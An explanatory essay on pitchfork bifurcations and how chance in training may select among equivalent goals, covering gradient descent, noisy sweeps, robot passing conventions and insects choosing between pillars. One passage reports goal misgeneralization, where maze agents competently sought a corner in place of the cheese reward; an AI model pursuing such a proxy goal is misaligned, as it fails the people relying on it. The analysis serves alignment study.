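# Pitchfork symmetry breaking and arbitrary selection among equivalent goals

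## Attractors, symmetry and equivalent goals

Symmetry breaking occurs when a system whose rules treat several outcomes alike ends up in one of them. Its simplest mathematical model is the pitchfork bifurcation, in which a balanced state becomes unstable and two mirror-image states appear on either side of it. A small disturbance then determines which of the two the system enters. Something similar can happen when a neural network is trained. If several goals would earn the same score, the score cannot determine which one the trained network has. Which goal it has may instead depend on the random numbers with which training began.

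In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) studied robots that had learned to avoid one another by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The reward favoured reaching a destination quickly and penalized collisions, but it included no rule about which side to pass on. Two robots that had to swap places could both veer right or both veer left, and either way took the same time. The trained robots nevertheless passed on the right when they met head-on. Two robots of different sizes and speeds passed on the left, which differs from the human habit. Chen and colleagues attributed these conventions largely to the network's starting values and the randomly generated practice cases. When they wanted a particular side, they added a small penalty for the other one. This let them train a left-handed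 and a right-handed policy from the same starting values.

The four-legged robots in *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (2026) also came to yield to the right, for instance when they met on a narrow bridge, although their training objective had no term for coordinated turns. The paper's hypothesis is that the pattern lowers the risk of collision and speeds up movement in a crowd. That would explain why the robots all yield to the same side, but not why they yield to the right, since yielding to the left would presumably work as well if they all did it.

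### States, attractors and basins

Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change by a fixed rule, provides terms for such cases. The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the rule, determines what happens next. An equilibrium is a state that the rule leaves unchanged.

A few lines of code are enough to show the rest. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, describes a program that computes the square root of two by taking small steps downhill on the function (x² − 2)², starting from the guess x = 1. The state is the single number x. For very small steps the rule is

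dx/dt = −4x(x² − 2),

which is zero at √2, at −√2 and at 0. Near √2 the rule pushes x back whichever way someone nudges it, and this makes √2 an attractor: a state, or set of states, to which the system returns after small disturbances. Flint points out that one can overwrite the estimate while the program is running and still get the right answer.

That holds only for positive numbers. If the estimate is overwritten with −1, the program settles on −√2, the mirror-image attractor. If it is overwritten with exactly 0, the program stays there, at an equilibrium that any slight change would move it away from. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the system ends in it. Under the continuous rule, the basin of √2 is all the positive numbers and the basin of −√2 is all the negative ones, with zero as the border between them.

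When the state consists of two or more numbers, the border between basins often runs through a saddle, an equilibrium that attracts along some directions and repels along others, like a mountain pass. Dercole and Rinaldi (2011) describe the two-dimensional case in *Dynamical Systems and Their Bifurcations*. Almost every path that starts near the saddle leaves it, but two paths run into it, and these two paths together with the saddle separate one basin from the next. Two starting points that are very close together but on opposite sides of that line end in different attractors. A bifurcation is a change in this arrangement that occurs when a constant in the rule passes a critical value, and the pitchfork is the bifurcation that turns one attractor into two.

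### Training as a dynamical system

A neural network computes its output from its input by means of a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, treat training as a dynamical system whose state is the full list of weights, θ. The loss L(θ) measures the average error on the training examples. One can picture it as a landscape in which every point is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves downhill in steps:

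θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − η∇L(θₙ),

where ∇L is the slope and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The starting point θ₀ is the initialization, usually a random draw.

As the step size η shrinks towards zero, gradient descent becomes gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), in which the weights move continuously downhill. Theorists like gradient flow because it is much easier to solve, but computers take finite steps. Every strict local minimum is an attractor under gradient flow, whereas gradient descent can settle only where the curvature of the loss is below about 2/η, and its loss may rise from one step to the next late in training. Results about gradient flow therefore may not hold exactly for gradient descent.

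Practical training adds another source of chance, because each step uses only a random batch of the examples. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random draws. It usually sets both the initialization and the order of the data, as it does for the language models that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained for *PolyPythias*. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the two separately in language models with 300 million weights, using five runs for each kind of randomness. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Five runs give only rough estimates, but either source alone seems to produce nearly all of the spread. So an outcome that changes with the seed may not depend on the initialization.

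Modern networks tend to have more weights than the data can determine, so there is usually more than one minimum that training could reach. If a network has D weights and must match N examples with q output numbers each, and D is larger than qN, then for almost every data set the weights with zero loss, if there are any, form a surface of dimension D − qN. Chemnitz and colleagues conclude that one has to ask which minimum training reaches, as well as whether it reaches one.

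Their smallest example has two weights and the loss (1 − θ₁θ₂)². This can be read as the loss of a network that multiplies its input by θ₁ and then by θ₂, and should return the input unchanged. The loss is zero on the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1, which has two separate pieces, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. A saddle lies between them at the origin. Gradient flow moves the weights toward the saddle along the line θ₁ = −θ₂ and away from it along the line θ₁ = θ₂. The sum θ₁ + θ₂ never changes sign under this flow, so the line θ₁ = −θ₂ is the border between the two basins. Training ends on the positive piece if the initial weights have a positive sum, and on the negative piece if their sum is negative.

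Here the initialization completely determines which of the two pieces the network ends up on. The network computes the same function on both, because two minus signs cancel.

### Two senses of "goal"

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a wide basin of attraction to a small set of target configurations, even when disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley is a weak example, because it rolls back when pushed but gets stuck behind a barrier. If the system also includes a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom, it can cope with barriers too. A goal in this sense is a target set and doesn't imply desires or plans. *Defining optimization*, an essay on definitions of this type, objects that any system with an attractor then counts as optimizing, however simple it is. The objection is fair if the aim is to pick out agents, but it matters less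 for predicting where a system will end up and how hard it is to divert.

In the other sense, which concerns trained agents, a goal is what an agent competently pursues when its situation differs from those in training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the problem of predicting what an agent will do in an unfamiliar environment from how it was trained. The study covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 environments unlike those of its training. The definition requires competence because an agent that wanders aimlessly in a new maze gives no evidence of a goal, while one that goes directly to the wrong place does.

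Both senses lead to talk of attractors, and it is easy to slide from one kind of attractor to another. An attractor of the training process is a set of weights. An attractor of the agent's behaviour is an outcome in the world. To probe the former, one would disturb the weights and resume training. To probe the latter, one leaves the weights alone and disturbs the world, as Chen and colleagues did when they shifted the robots' starting positions. After a small shift the robots still passed on the right. After a larger one they changed sides, because the other way round had become shorter and smoother. Their habit held up against disturbance, but only within limits. (It is a stretch to call a passing side a goal, when the robots' destination is their goal in any ordinary sense. It is still a useful case, because the alternatives are so exactly matched.)

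Weights determine behaviour. Flint notes that changing a few memory registers in a robot that moves a vase can make it deliver the vase somewhere else, just as reliably. But the two-weight network shows that a large difference in weights can also leave behaviour unchanged, so an accident in training may or may not affect what a network does.

### Three ways for goals to be equivalent

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves a chosen property unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the example of a regular triangle, which looks the same under each of three rotations (including rotation by zero degrees) and three reflections. For trained agents, the kind of symmetry depends on what is transformed and what stays the same.

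A parameter symmetry transforms a network's weights without changing the function they compute. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves every output the same. In tanh networks, so does flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a hidden unit. For a single layer of ten such units, these two operations generate 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, versions of the same network. Zhao and colleagues report that for tanh networks, under known conditions, these operations account for all the different weights that give the same function. They also use "symmetry" for looser cases, where only the output on a particular batch of data, or the average loss over a distribution, is guaranteed to stay the same. From here on, "parameter symmetry" means the strict kind, which holds for every input. As *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for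 ReLU Networks* (2026) observes, a quantity that changes under such a transformation is a property of the particular choice of weights, not of the learned function. Two "goals" that differ only in this way are therefore the same goal.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) defines task symmetries for teams of agents that share a reward. A symmetry is a relabelling of the states, actions and observations, and if necessary the agents, that leaves the transition probabilities, observation probabilities, rewards and starting conditions unchanged. Relabelling any policy in the same way therefore leaves its expected reward unchanged. For two robots in an open space, mirror reflection is such a relabelling, and it turns passing on the right into passing on the left.

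Treutlein and colleagues also give a simpler example. Two players each pull one of ten levers and receive a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth, so the nine are interchangeable but the tenth is not. Players who train together settle on one of the nine, though the reward doesn't favour it over the other eight. Unlike swapping hidden units, switching levers changes observable behaviour. This matters when players from separate training runs are paired, because they may have settled on different levers.

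Different goals can also be training-equivalent, meaning that they earn the same score in every situation met in training, without any symmetry between them. The abstract of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a proxy goal that rewards much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, but not in new environments. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts the standard example, in which agents learned to run mazes where the cheese, their reward, was consistently in the upper right-hand corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, they navigated competently to that corner and ignored the cheese. Reaching the cheese and reaching the corner had been training-equivalent goals.

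The corner and the cheese are tied as goals only as long as the designer keeps putting the cheese in the corner. No relabelling of the maze turns one into the other, and if the cheese is moved, only the policy that seeks it collects the reward. When a symmetry of the task relates two goals, the tie persists in every situation that respects the symmetry, and more training data of that kind will never break it.

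The two cases also differ in symmetry, and much of the argument about accidental goals depends on this difference. Left and right are equivalent for the task, so if the network and its random initialization also favor neither side, each should come up equally often. The corner and the cheese earn the same score but are otherwise different. One may be far easier for a network to learn, in which case every seed might lead to the same goal and chance would have little effect. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general result that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may leave an agent pursuing the wrong one. The result does not establish whether the seed or something more systematic determines which goal the agent learns.

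Chance clearly helps determine which of several billion equivalent sets of weights a training run reaches, and nobody using the network could tell the difference. Does chance also determine which side the robots pass on, the choice of the corner over the cheese, or both?

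## How one attractor splits into two

Flint's square-root program already contains a pitchfork bifurcation. It appears once the program has to find the square root of an arbitrary number r instead of 2. The program then moves downhill on (x² − r)², by the rule dx/dt = −4x(x² − r). The factor of 4 affects only the speed, so one can remove it by changing the unit of time. This leaves the standard equation of the supercritical pitchfork:

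dx/dt = rx − x³.

When r is negative, it has no real square roots, and the program settles on 0 from every starting point. As r rises through zero, this single attractor splits into two, the positive and negative square roots of r, and the program ends at one or the other.

### The equation and its landscape

The right-hand side factors into x(r − x²), which is zero when x = 0 or x² = r. The only equilibrium for negative r is 0, while for positive r the equilibria are 0, √r and −√r.

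The derivative of the right-hand side, r − 3x², shows which equilibria are stable. A small displacement from an equilibrium shrinks if the derivative there is negative and grows if it is positive. At x = 0 the derivative is r, so this equilibrium is stable for negative r and unstable for positive r. At ±√r it is r − 3r = −2r, so the two new equilibria, which exist only for positive r, are stable.

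With r = 0.25, for example, the attractors are x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. A system that starts at 0.001 ends at 0.5, and one that starts at −0.001 ends at −0.5. Each takes about 23 units of time to cover half the distance, and stays within 0.1 of zero for more than 18 of them.

One can also picture the equation as a ball rolling slowly downhill on the potential

V(x) = −rx²/2 + x⁴/4,

because dx/dt is minus the slope of V. (Apart from a constant, V is a quarter of the program's loss.) When r is negative, both terms rise away from zero and there is a single well. When r is positive, the first term is negative and dominates close to zero, which turns the bottom of the well into a hump. Further out the x⁴ term takes over and the walls rise again. The result is two equally deep wells at ±√r, with a hump of height r²/4 between them.

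At r = 0 the bottom of the well is very flat, and the system returns to it slowly. Moving from x = 1 to x = 0.1 takes 49.5 units of time, compared with about 2 when r = −1.

In the subcritical form, dx/dt = rx + x³, the two outer equilibria exist only for negative r and are unstable, so when r becomes positive the system has no nearby stable equilibrium to settle into.

### Why symmetry makes the pitchfork typical

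Mirror symmetry leaves little alternative to the cubic equation. Suppose the rule is dx/dt = f(x), and the mirror image of every solution is also a solution. The mirror image −x(t) changes at the rate −f(x), while the rule requires the rate f(−x). So f(−x) = −f(x), meaning that f is an odd function. This is the simplest case of equivariance, which means that transforming the state and then applying the rule gives the same result as applying the rule and then transforming.

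Near zero, a smooth f has the form c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³ + …, where c₀ and c₂ are zero because f is odd. Zero is therefore always an equilibrium, and the cubic term is the first that can halt growth away from it. A pitchfork bifurcation occurs if c₁ passes through zero as some parameter changes and c₃ is not zero. It is supercritical if c₃ is negative.

Without the symmetry, c₀ and c₂ return. Crawford (1991), in *Introduction to bifurcation theory*, calls a bifurcation generic if it still occurs after a slight change to the equations. When only one parameter varies, the typical case is the saddle-node bifurcation. In dx/dt = r − x², for example, a stable and an unstable equilibrium appear together where there were none. Only one of them is an attractor, so there is no arbitrary selection between equivalent attractors. Crawford treats the pitchfork as the special case that comes with reflection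 symmetry.

In *Recent advances in symmetric and network dynamics* (2015), Golubitsky and Stewart describe the pitchfork geometrically as the slice b = 0 through a larger family of equations, x³ + ax + b = 0. Symmetry forces b to be zero, which would otherwise happen only by coincidence. A nonzero b acts as a bias term. In decisions, a small difference in value between the options opens the pitchfork toward the better one, according to *A model-independent theory of consensus and dissensus decision making* (2019).

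*The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* (Alexander, 2026) applies this analysis to the loss landscape of a two-layer network. Each hidden unit passes its input z through the function (1 − λ)z + λ tanh(z), so the network is linear at λ = 0 and an ordinary tanh network at λ = 1. The parameter λ corresponds to r and is a setting of the architecture, not training time. The second-layer weights stay fixed throughout.

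Alexander's general result makes three assumptions. An equilibrium, meaning a setting of the weights where the slope of the loss is zero, must persist and move smoothly as λ changes. At a critical λ, the curvature of the loss there must vanish in exactly one direction, and it must pass through zero at a nonzero speed. The landscape nearby then reduces to one equation for the displacement a in the flat direction. In general this equation has an a² term, and the bifurcation is transcritical, meaning that a second equilibrium passes through the first and the two exchange stability. If the reduced loss is the same for a and −a, the a² term vanishes, and the bifurcation is a pitchfork as long as the a³ term does not also vanish. If no equilibrium persists through the critical value, the typical case is again the saddle-node.

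Alexander's smallest example has two hidden units with equal output weights, so swapping the units changes nothing. At λ = 0 the loss depends only on the sum of their input weights, so it stays the same if one weight rises as much as the other falls. As soon as λ is positive, this flat direction becomes a double well with a hump where the weights are equal. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because it needs a critical value inside the range of λ and this split happens at the edge, λ = 0. The two wells differ only in which unit has which weight, so the accident that decides between them does not affect behaviour.

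A second network had ten hidden units with different output weights, which removes the swap symmetry. The curvature reached zero at λ ≈ 0.72. The coefficient that must be zero for a pitchfork was −0.0028, compared with 0.622 for the next coefficient. Under the theorem, this is a transcritical bifurcation, though very close to a pitchfork. Alexander attributes the closeness to tanh having no curvature at zero, and expects a clearly transcritical case for activations such as the sigmoid.

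The evidence for two wells is weaker in these less symmetric networks. With ten units, the plotted loss shows a single well flattening out. With three, five or eight units, the minimizing algorithm moved to a new minimum soon after the critical value, which Alexander takes as a sign of a pitchfork. But a transcritical bifurcation would also have produced a new minimum.

### Curie's principle

If x is exactly zero, rx − x³ is also zero, and the system stays balanced on top of the hump forever. This illustrates the principle, published by the physicist Pierre Curie in 1894, that the symmetries of a cause reappear in its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) compares it with the story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equivalent bundles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

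For deterministic laws the principle has a short proof, due to Alan Chalmers and set out by Castellani and Ismael (2016), in *Which Curie's Principle?*. Let C be the initial state, E the later state and f the law that leads from one to the other, so that E = f(C). Let T be a transformation that the law respects, which means that T(f(C)) = f(T(C)). If the initial state is symmetric, then T(C) = C, and therefore

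T(E) = T(f(C)) = f(T(C)) = f(C) = E.

So the later state is also symmetric. In the pitchfork, T changes the sign of x, so zero is the only state it leaves unchanged.

The argument is more useful in reverse, for tracing an asymmetric outcome to its source. Castellani and Ismael give the example of a frog's egg, which begins as an apparently uniform sphere in apparently uniform fluid and becomes a frog. If the process is deterministic, either the egg had hidden asymmetries from the start, the surroundings introduced them, or the law of development was not symmetric. Similarly, when a neural network ends up on one of two branches, the asymmetry may lie in the initial weights, in the random order of the data, or in an architecture or objective that slightly favours one side.

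The symmetry survives when the system takes a branch. Reflection swaps √r and −√r, so it changes each member of the pair but leaves the pair unchanged. Stewart and Golubitsky use the term "Extended Curie's principle" for this situation (Brading, Castellani and Teh 2023, *Notes to Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking*). Probabilities can behave in the same way. A spherical radioactive atom emits a particle in one direction, but all directions are equally probable (Norton 2016, *Curie's Truism*). A single outcome is therefore poor evidence about whether a system is symmetric, and testing for symmetry takes many runs.

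Philosophers disagree about how much Curie's principle says. Norton considers it a tautology whose success depends on what one labels a cause. A ball thrown horizontally curves downward, which breaks the symmetry of its initial motion, so the principle fails if that motion is the only cause but succeeds if the gravitational field counts as a cause too. Castellani and Ismael reply that Curie used "cause" to mean only one side of a functional relationship, and that a necessary truth can still help a scientist decide where to look. Roberts (2013), in *The simple failure of Curie's principle*, argues that the standard formulation is false for time reversal. Roberts's 2012 draft uses the example of a bob on a spring. A bob released from rest starts in a state that looks the same with time reversed, but it soon has a velocity, which time reversal would flip. Roberts (2016), in *Curie's hazard*,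 adds that such failures underpin the discovery that some particle processes differ from their mirror images.

None of this affects the pitchfork much. The reflection x → −x meets the proof's condition on T, but time reversal does not, because it turns forward evolution into backward evolution. Norton also describes a specially shaped frictionless dome on which Newton's laws allow a motionless particle at the top to start sliding at any moment and in any direction. This cannot happen in the pitchfork equation, because its right-hand side is smooth, so every starting point has exactly one future trajectory.

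### More than two options

Many systems have more than two equivalent states to fall into. If one presses down on a thin vertical stick, it stays straight until the force reaches a critical value and then bends, and it can bend in any direction. A simple model uses two coordinates, x and y, for the sideways displacement:

dx/dt = rx − (x² + y²)x, dy/dt = ry − (x² + y²)y.

The distance R from the centre then follows the pitchfork equation, dR/dt = rR − R³, while the direction stays constant. For positive r, the stable states form a ring of radius √r. According to *The Meaning and Facets of `Symmetry' in Physics* (2026), the laws do not constrain which lowest-energy state such systems enter. In this model, the direction of the initial displacement determines the state, however small the displacement was.

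The ring differs from a pair of wells in how the system responds to a push. The system returns if pushed off the ring, but stays where the push left it if pushed along the ring. The ring as a whole is therefore an attractor, but its individual points are not, so the outcome can drift long after the symmetry has broken.

A finite set of interchangeable options, such as the nine equal levers in Treutlein and colleagues' coordination game, has permutation symmetry, so shuffling the options does not change the problem. *Breaking indecision in multi-agent, multi-option dynamics* (2022) represents such a choice by the value each agent assigns to each option. In a state of indecision, all these values are equal, and a decision begins when that state loses stability.

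N numbers that sum to zero can describe how a single agent with N options departs from indecision. Arjevani and Field (2021) recall Field and Richardson's result that new branches typically leave the symmetric state along axes of symmetry. On such an axis, the options fall into two groups, and all options in a group have the same value. With three options, the departure could be proportional to (2, −1, −1), where one option pulls ahead, or to (1, 1, −2), where one falls behind, so symmetry breaking may eliminate an option before it selects one.

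The quadratic term also returns with three options. With two, changing the sign turns (1, −1) into (−1, 1), which is the same state with the options swapped. But no reordering turns (2, −1, −1) into (−2, 1, 1), so permutation symmetry allows a term in a² along this axis, and the typical bifurcation is transcritical. The new states close to indecision are then saddles on both sides of the critical value, so the system doesn't settle in them and jumps to a more distant state. When N is even and the options divide into two equal halves, changing the sign again only swaps the options, so the bifurcation is a pitchfork.

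### Animals between two targets

When an animal approaches two identical objects, the branches are literally goals. *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives* (Sridhar, Li and colleagues, 2021) begins with a model of how a brain might combine the directions of several targets. Groups of neurons excite one another if they represent similar directions and inhibit one another if they represent very different ones. When the targets are far away, the angle between them is small and the animal heads for a point in the middle. As it gets closer, the angle widens until the middle course becomes unstable and the animal turns toward one of the targets. The angle corresponds to r, and the animal changes it by moving.

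In virtual reality, 30 tethered fruit flies and 57 young desert locusts faced two identical black pillars in white surroundings, and another 30 flies and 99 locusts faced three. The analysis kept 122 of the 156 locusts. Most of the insects that approached a pillar first headed between the two, then turned toward one when the angle between the pillars reached about 110° for flies and 90° for locusts. Both species can distinguish objects just a few degrees apart, so they could see two separate pillars while heading for the middle. About 30% of the insects went straight to one pillar.

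With three pillars, the insects usually eliminated one of the outer pillars first and then chose between the remaining two. This fits the geometry, because only the outer two are interchangeable. A reflection swaps them and leaves the middle one in place, so the first split is again between mirror images.

Sridhar and colleagues also tested zebrafish, which like to follow other fish. When 198 of them swam behind two virtual fish, they stayed in the middle if the two were close together, and followed one or the other if the gap was wide.

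Later theory suggests that the split need not be a supercritical pitchfork. Gorbonos, Gov and Couzin (2023) analysed the same type of model in *The Geometrical Structure of Bifurcations During Spatial Decision-Making* and found that the middle course turns into a saddle with a new minimum on either side. When the neurons are noisy enough, the change is continuous. With less noise, the middle course and commitment to one target are both stable over a range of angles, so the animal's direction can depend on where it was heading before. The critical angle also depends on how the neurons respond. In *From Vision to Decision* (2026), which uses a related model to steer robots, the smallest critical angle is about 124°.

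Sridhar and colleagues describe the insects' choice between identical pillars as random, but their test for the split does not show that both sides were equally likely, because they folded the paths about the line of symmetry before fitting it. Individual preferences may also account for some of the apparent randomness. The paper cites earlier work in which about a quarter of fruit flies had a strong, lasting and non-inherited preference for left or right in a Y-shaped maze. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that such handedness could explain some of the direct paths. A population of these flies could divide evenly between two pillars even if many of the flies each went to the same side every time.

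## What decides which branch is taken

In the symmetric pitchfork equation, the sign of the starting position determines which branch the system takes. Real systems are rarely exactly symmetric, so a slight bias usually pushes them toward one side, and random disturbances continue after the start. The branch therefore depends on the starting position, the bias and the noise. Their relative influence depends on how fast the system passes through the bifurcation.

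### The imperfect pitchfork

A bias term h, which stands for a small constant push, turns the equation into

dx/dt = h + rx − x³.

Its equilibria are the points where x³ − rx equals h. For positive r, the curve x³ − rx climbs to a peak of height 2r^(3/2)/(3√3), drops to a trough equally far below zero, and then climbs again. A horizontal line at height h crosses the curve three times if it runs between the trough and the peak, and only once if it runs above or below both. Two stable states therefore exist only while

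|h| < 2r^(3/2)/(3√3).

For r = 1, the limit on the push is about 0.385. A stronger push leaves only the favoured branch, so the starting position no longer matters.

A weaker bias leaves both branches in place but disconnects them. If h is positive and r rises from below zero, the single equilibrium starts slightly above zero and moves smoothly upward to become the positive branch. The negative branch appears later, at r = 3(h/2)^(2/3), in a saddle-node bifurcation that also creates the unstable equilibrium between the two branches. Nené, Rivington and Zaikin (2018), in *Sensitivity of asymmetric rate-dependent critical systems to initial conditions*, use this imperfect pitchfork to model how cells commit to one of two fates. They give the distance between the stable branches when the negative one appears as 3(h/2)^(1/3). For h = 0.001, the negative branch appears at r ≈ 0.019, 0.24 away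 from the positive one. A noiseless system that has settled into the single well beforehand will always follow the positive branch, however small h is.

Such a weak bias can have this effect because the well is almost flat at the bifurcation. A bias of 0.001 shifts the equilibrium by only 0.001 when r = −1, but by 0.1, the cube root of the bias, when r = 0. Once the two wells have formed, the bias matters much less. At r = 1 it makes one well about 0.002 deeper than the other, while the hump between them is 0.25 high. In simulations at r = 1 with a bias of 0.05, Nené and colleagues found that Gaussian noise had to be very strong to move many runs out of their starting well.

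### Starting near the top of the hump

Suppose r is already positive and stays constant, and the system starts close to zero with no noise afterwards. While x is small, x³ is negligible, which leaves dx/dt = h + rx. The solution is

x(t) = (x₀ + h/r)e^(rt) − h/r,

where x₀ is the starting position. The exponential soon outgrows the constant at the end, so the sign of x₀ + h/r determines the branch. In other words, the border between the basins has moved from zero to −h/r, and a constant push is worth the same as a head start of h/r. It isn't worth more, even though it never stops, because whatever it adds later has less time to grow.

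Now let x₀ vary from run to run, following a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The system takes the favoured branch if x₀ is greater than −h/r, which has probability

P = Φ(h/(rs)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function: Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With r = 1 and h = 0.001, a spread of s = 0.01 gives Φ(0.1), or 54%. A spread of 0.001 gives 84%. With s = 0.0001 the result is Φ(10), and the chance of the other branch is less than one in 10²³.

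A slight bias has more influence on which branch the system takes when the system's initial random displacement from the balance point is smaller. Starting the system almost exactly at that point leaves the outcome to chance only if the symmetry is exact. Otherwise, placing the system more carefully removes the randomness that was masking the bias.

The same solution shows how long the escape takes. The system reaches a distance a from zero after a time of about

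t ≈ (1/r) ln(a/|x₀ + h/r|),

provided that a is much larger than h/r but still small enough for the linear equation to hold. For the earlier example with r = 0.25, h = 0 and a start at 0.001, this gives 22 units of time to cover half the distance to the branch, and the full equation gives about 23. The time grows only with the logarithm of 1/|x₀ + h/r|, so starting ten times closer to the border adds just 2.3/r. It also follows that the runs that linger longest near zero were the close calls, in which a tiny change at the start would have switched the branch.

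Noise can supply the random starting point. Moss (1988), in *Chaotic and Bifurcating Nonlinear Systems Driven by Noise*, describes a circuit that goes abruptly from having one stable state to having two, with a noise generator running the whole time. When the change happens, the noise has already moved the circuit slightly off the balance point.

The pitchfork equation gives rough odds for such a case. Let σ be the noise strength, defined so that noise alone would add σ² to the variance of x per unit of time. If r jumps from −1 to 1, the noise before the jump gives x a standard deviation of σ/√2. The noise after the jump counts for an equal variance, which brings the total standard deviation to σ. The bias h also counts twice, first by displacing the well and then by pushing the system while it is on the hump. The probability of the favoured branch is then Φ(2h/σ), or 58% for h = 0.001 and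 σ = 0.01.

### Passing slowly through the bifurcation

A gradual change in r can give quite different odds. Let r = μt, so that μ is the speed of the sweep and the bifurcation comes at t = 0. With noise throughout, the equation is

dx = (h + μtx − x³)dt + σ dW,

where dW is a random step with mean zero and variance dt. Jansons and Lythe, in *Stochastic calculus*, solved the case without bias by dropping the cubic term, and the bias is easy to add.

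With neither push nor noise, x would be proportional to e^(μt²/2), which shrinks before the bifurcation and grows after it. Dividing x by this factor gives a quantity z that has the same sign as x and changes only through the bias and the noise:

dz = e^(−μt²/2)(h dt + σ dW).

The weight e^(−μt²/2) is a bell curve centred on the bifurcation, with a width of about 1/√μ. A disturbance long before the bifurcation dies away, and one long after it comes too late to compete with displacements that have been growing in the meantime. Over the whole sweep, the bias adds h√(2π/μ) to z. The noise adds a random amount with standard deviation σ(π/μ)^(1/4). The probability that z ends up on the favoured side depends on the ratio of the two:

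P = Φ(√2 (h/σ)(π/μ)^(1/4)).

With h = 0.001 and σ = 0.01 again, the chance of taking the branch favored by the bias is about 57% for a fast sweep with μ = 1, about 72% for μ = 0.01, and about 97% for μ = 0.0001. Slowing the sweep lengthens the period around the bifurcation when disturbances can affect the choice. The effect of the bias grows in proportion to the length of this period, but the effect of the noise grows only with its square root, because random pushes partly cancel. Doubling the ratio of the two effects requires a sweep 16 times slower.

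Jansons and Lythe note that the linear calculation requires σ to be much smaller than √μ. At μ = 0.0001, √μ is 0.01, the same as σ, so the 97% figure is at the edge of the formula's valid range. Making h and σ both ten times smaller gives the same 97% well within that range. When the noise is much stronger than √μ, paths move back and forth between the branches several times before settling on one.

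Nené and colleagues used an equivalent formula and simulated 1,000 paths for each setting. A stronger bias raised the share of paths on the favoured branch, and a faster sweep lowered it. With Gaussian noise, the share fell toward 50% as the noise grew. With heavy-tailed noise, in which rare jumps are very large, increasing the noise above a strength of 0.08 raised the share until almost all paths took the favoured branch. They attribute this partly to the large jumps all being positive, the same direction as the bias. Such noise is partly a bias itself, so a test of arbitrary selection has to allow for it.

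If the sweep begins at a negative value r₀, the starting position x₀ contributes x₀e^(−r₀²/(2μ)) to z. For r₀ = −1 and μ = 0.01, the exponential is e^(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², so the starting position has practically no effect. Berglund and Gentz (2000) proved this for the symmetric case in *Pathwise description of dynamic pitchfork bifurcations with additive noise*. Once a path touches zero, it is equally likely to end on either side. Unless the noise is extremely weak, almost every path touches zero before the bifurcation, whichever side it started on. The probability of each branch is therefore exponentially close to one half.

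Starting position and noise can both make the outcome look random, but repeating the run from the same start can distinguish them. Without noise, every run takes the same branch. If the system is swept slowly through a symmetric pitchfork with noise, the runs divide evenly between the two branches. The corresponding test for a neural network is to retrain it from the same initialization with the data in a different order.

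### The delay before the split

A system stays near zero for some time after zero becomes unstable. Berglund and Gentz (2001), in *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation*, explain this bifurcation delay first for a symmetric system without noise. While r is negative, the distance from zero shrinks exponentially, and after the bifurcation it has to grow back by the same factor before it is noticeable. If r rises steadily from −1, the system therefore stays near zero until r is about 1. A slower sweep doesn't make the system leave at a lower r, because it gives the distance more time to shrink as well as more time to grow.

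Noise shortens the delay by keeping the system farther from zero. Berglund and Gentz proved in 2000 that, when the noise is moderate, paths stay within a distance of order σ/μ^(1/4) from zero until r reaches √μ. They then leave by the time r is of order √(μ|ln σ|) and follow one of the new branches. The probability of an exception is exponentially small. Jansons and Lythe give √(2μ|ln σ|) as the typical value of r at the jump. For μ = σ = 0.01 this is about 0.3, whereas a noiseless system that starts at r = −1 does not jump until r = 1.

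Because of the logarithm, even extremely weak noise has an effect. *Effect of additive noise on bifurcation delay* shows paths for μ = 0.02 that all receive the same random pushes, scaled to strengths from 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ up to 0.06. Jansons and Lythe's expression gives a jump at r ≈ 0.94 for the weakest noise and at r ≈ 0.58 for a strength of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Making the noise a million times stronger brings the jump forward by less than 40%.

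The results for moderate noise do not hold when the noise is very weak or very strong. If σ is exponentially small, below about e^(−K/μ) for some constant K, the noiseless delay can persist and the starting position can determine the branch. If σ is √μ or more, the paths wander so widely around the bifurcation that there is no clear delay. Berglund and Gentz therefore recommend that an experimenter who wants to map the branches by sweeping r keep μ well above σ² but well below 1/|ln σ|.

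The outcome is usually settled before the system visibly moves. Jansons and Lythe calculated when a path last crosses zero and so takes its final sign. In the linear equation with a slow symmetric sweep, half of all paths make their last crossing before the bifurcation, and about 82% have made it by r = √μ. The figures are somewhat lower in the full equation, because the cubic term pushes paths back toward zero. For μ = σ = 0.01, around four in five paths already have their final sign at r = 0.1. They are then typically only about 0.07 from zero, and the jump comes at around r = 0.3. A nudge at the time of the jump would have to be much larger than one at the bifurcation to change the branch.

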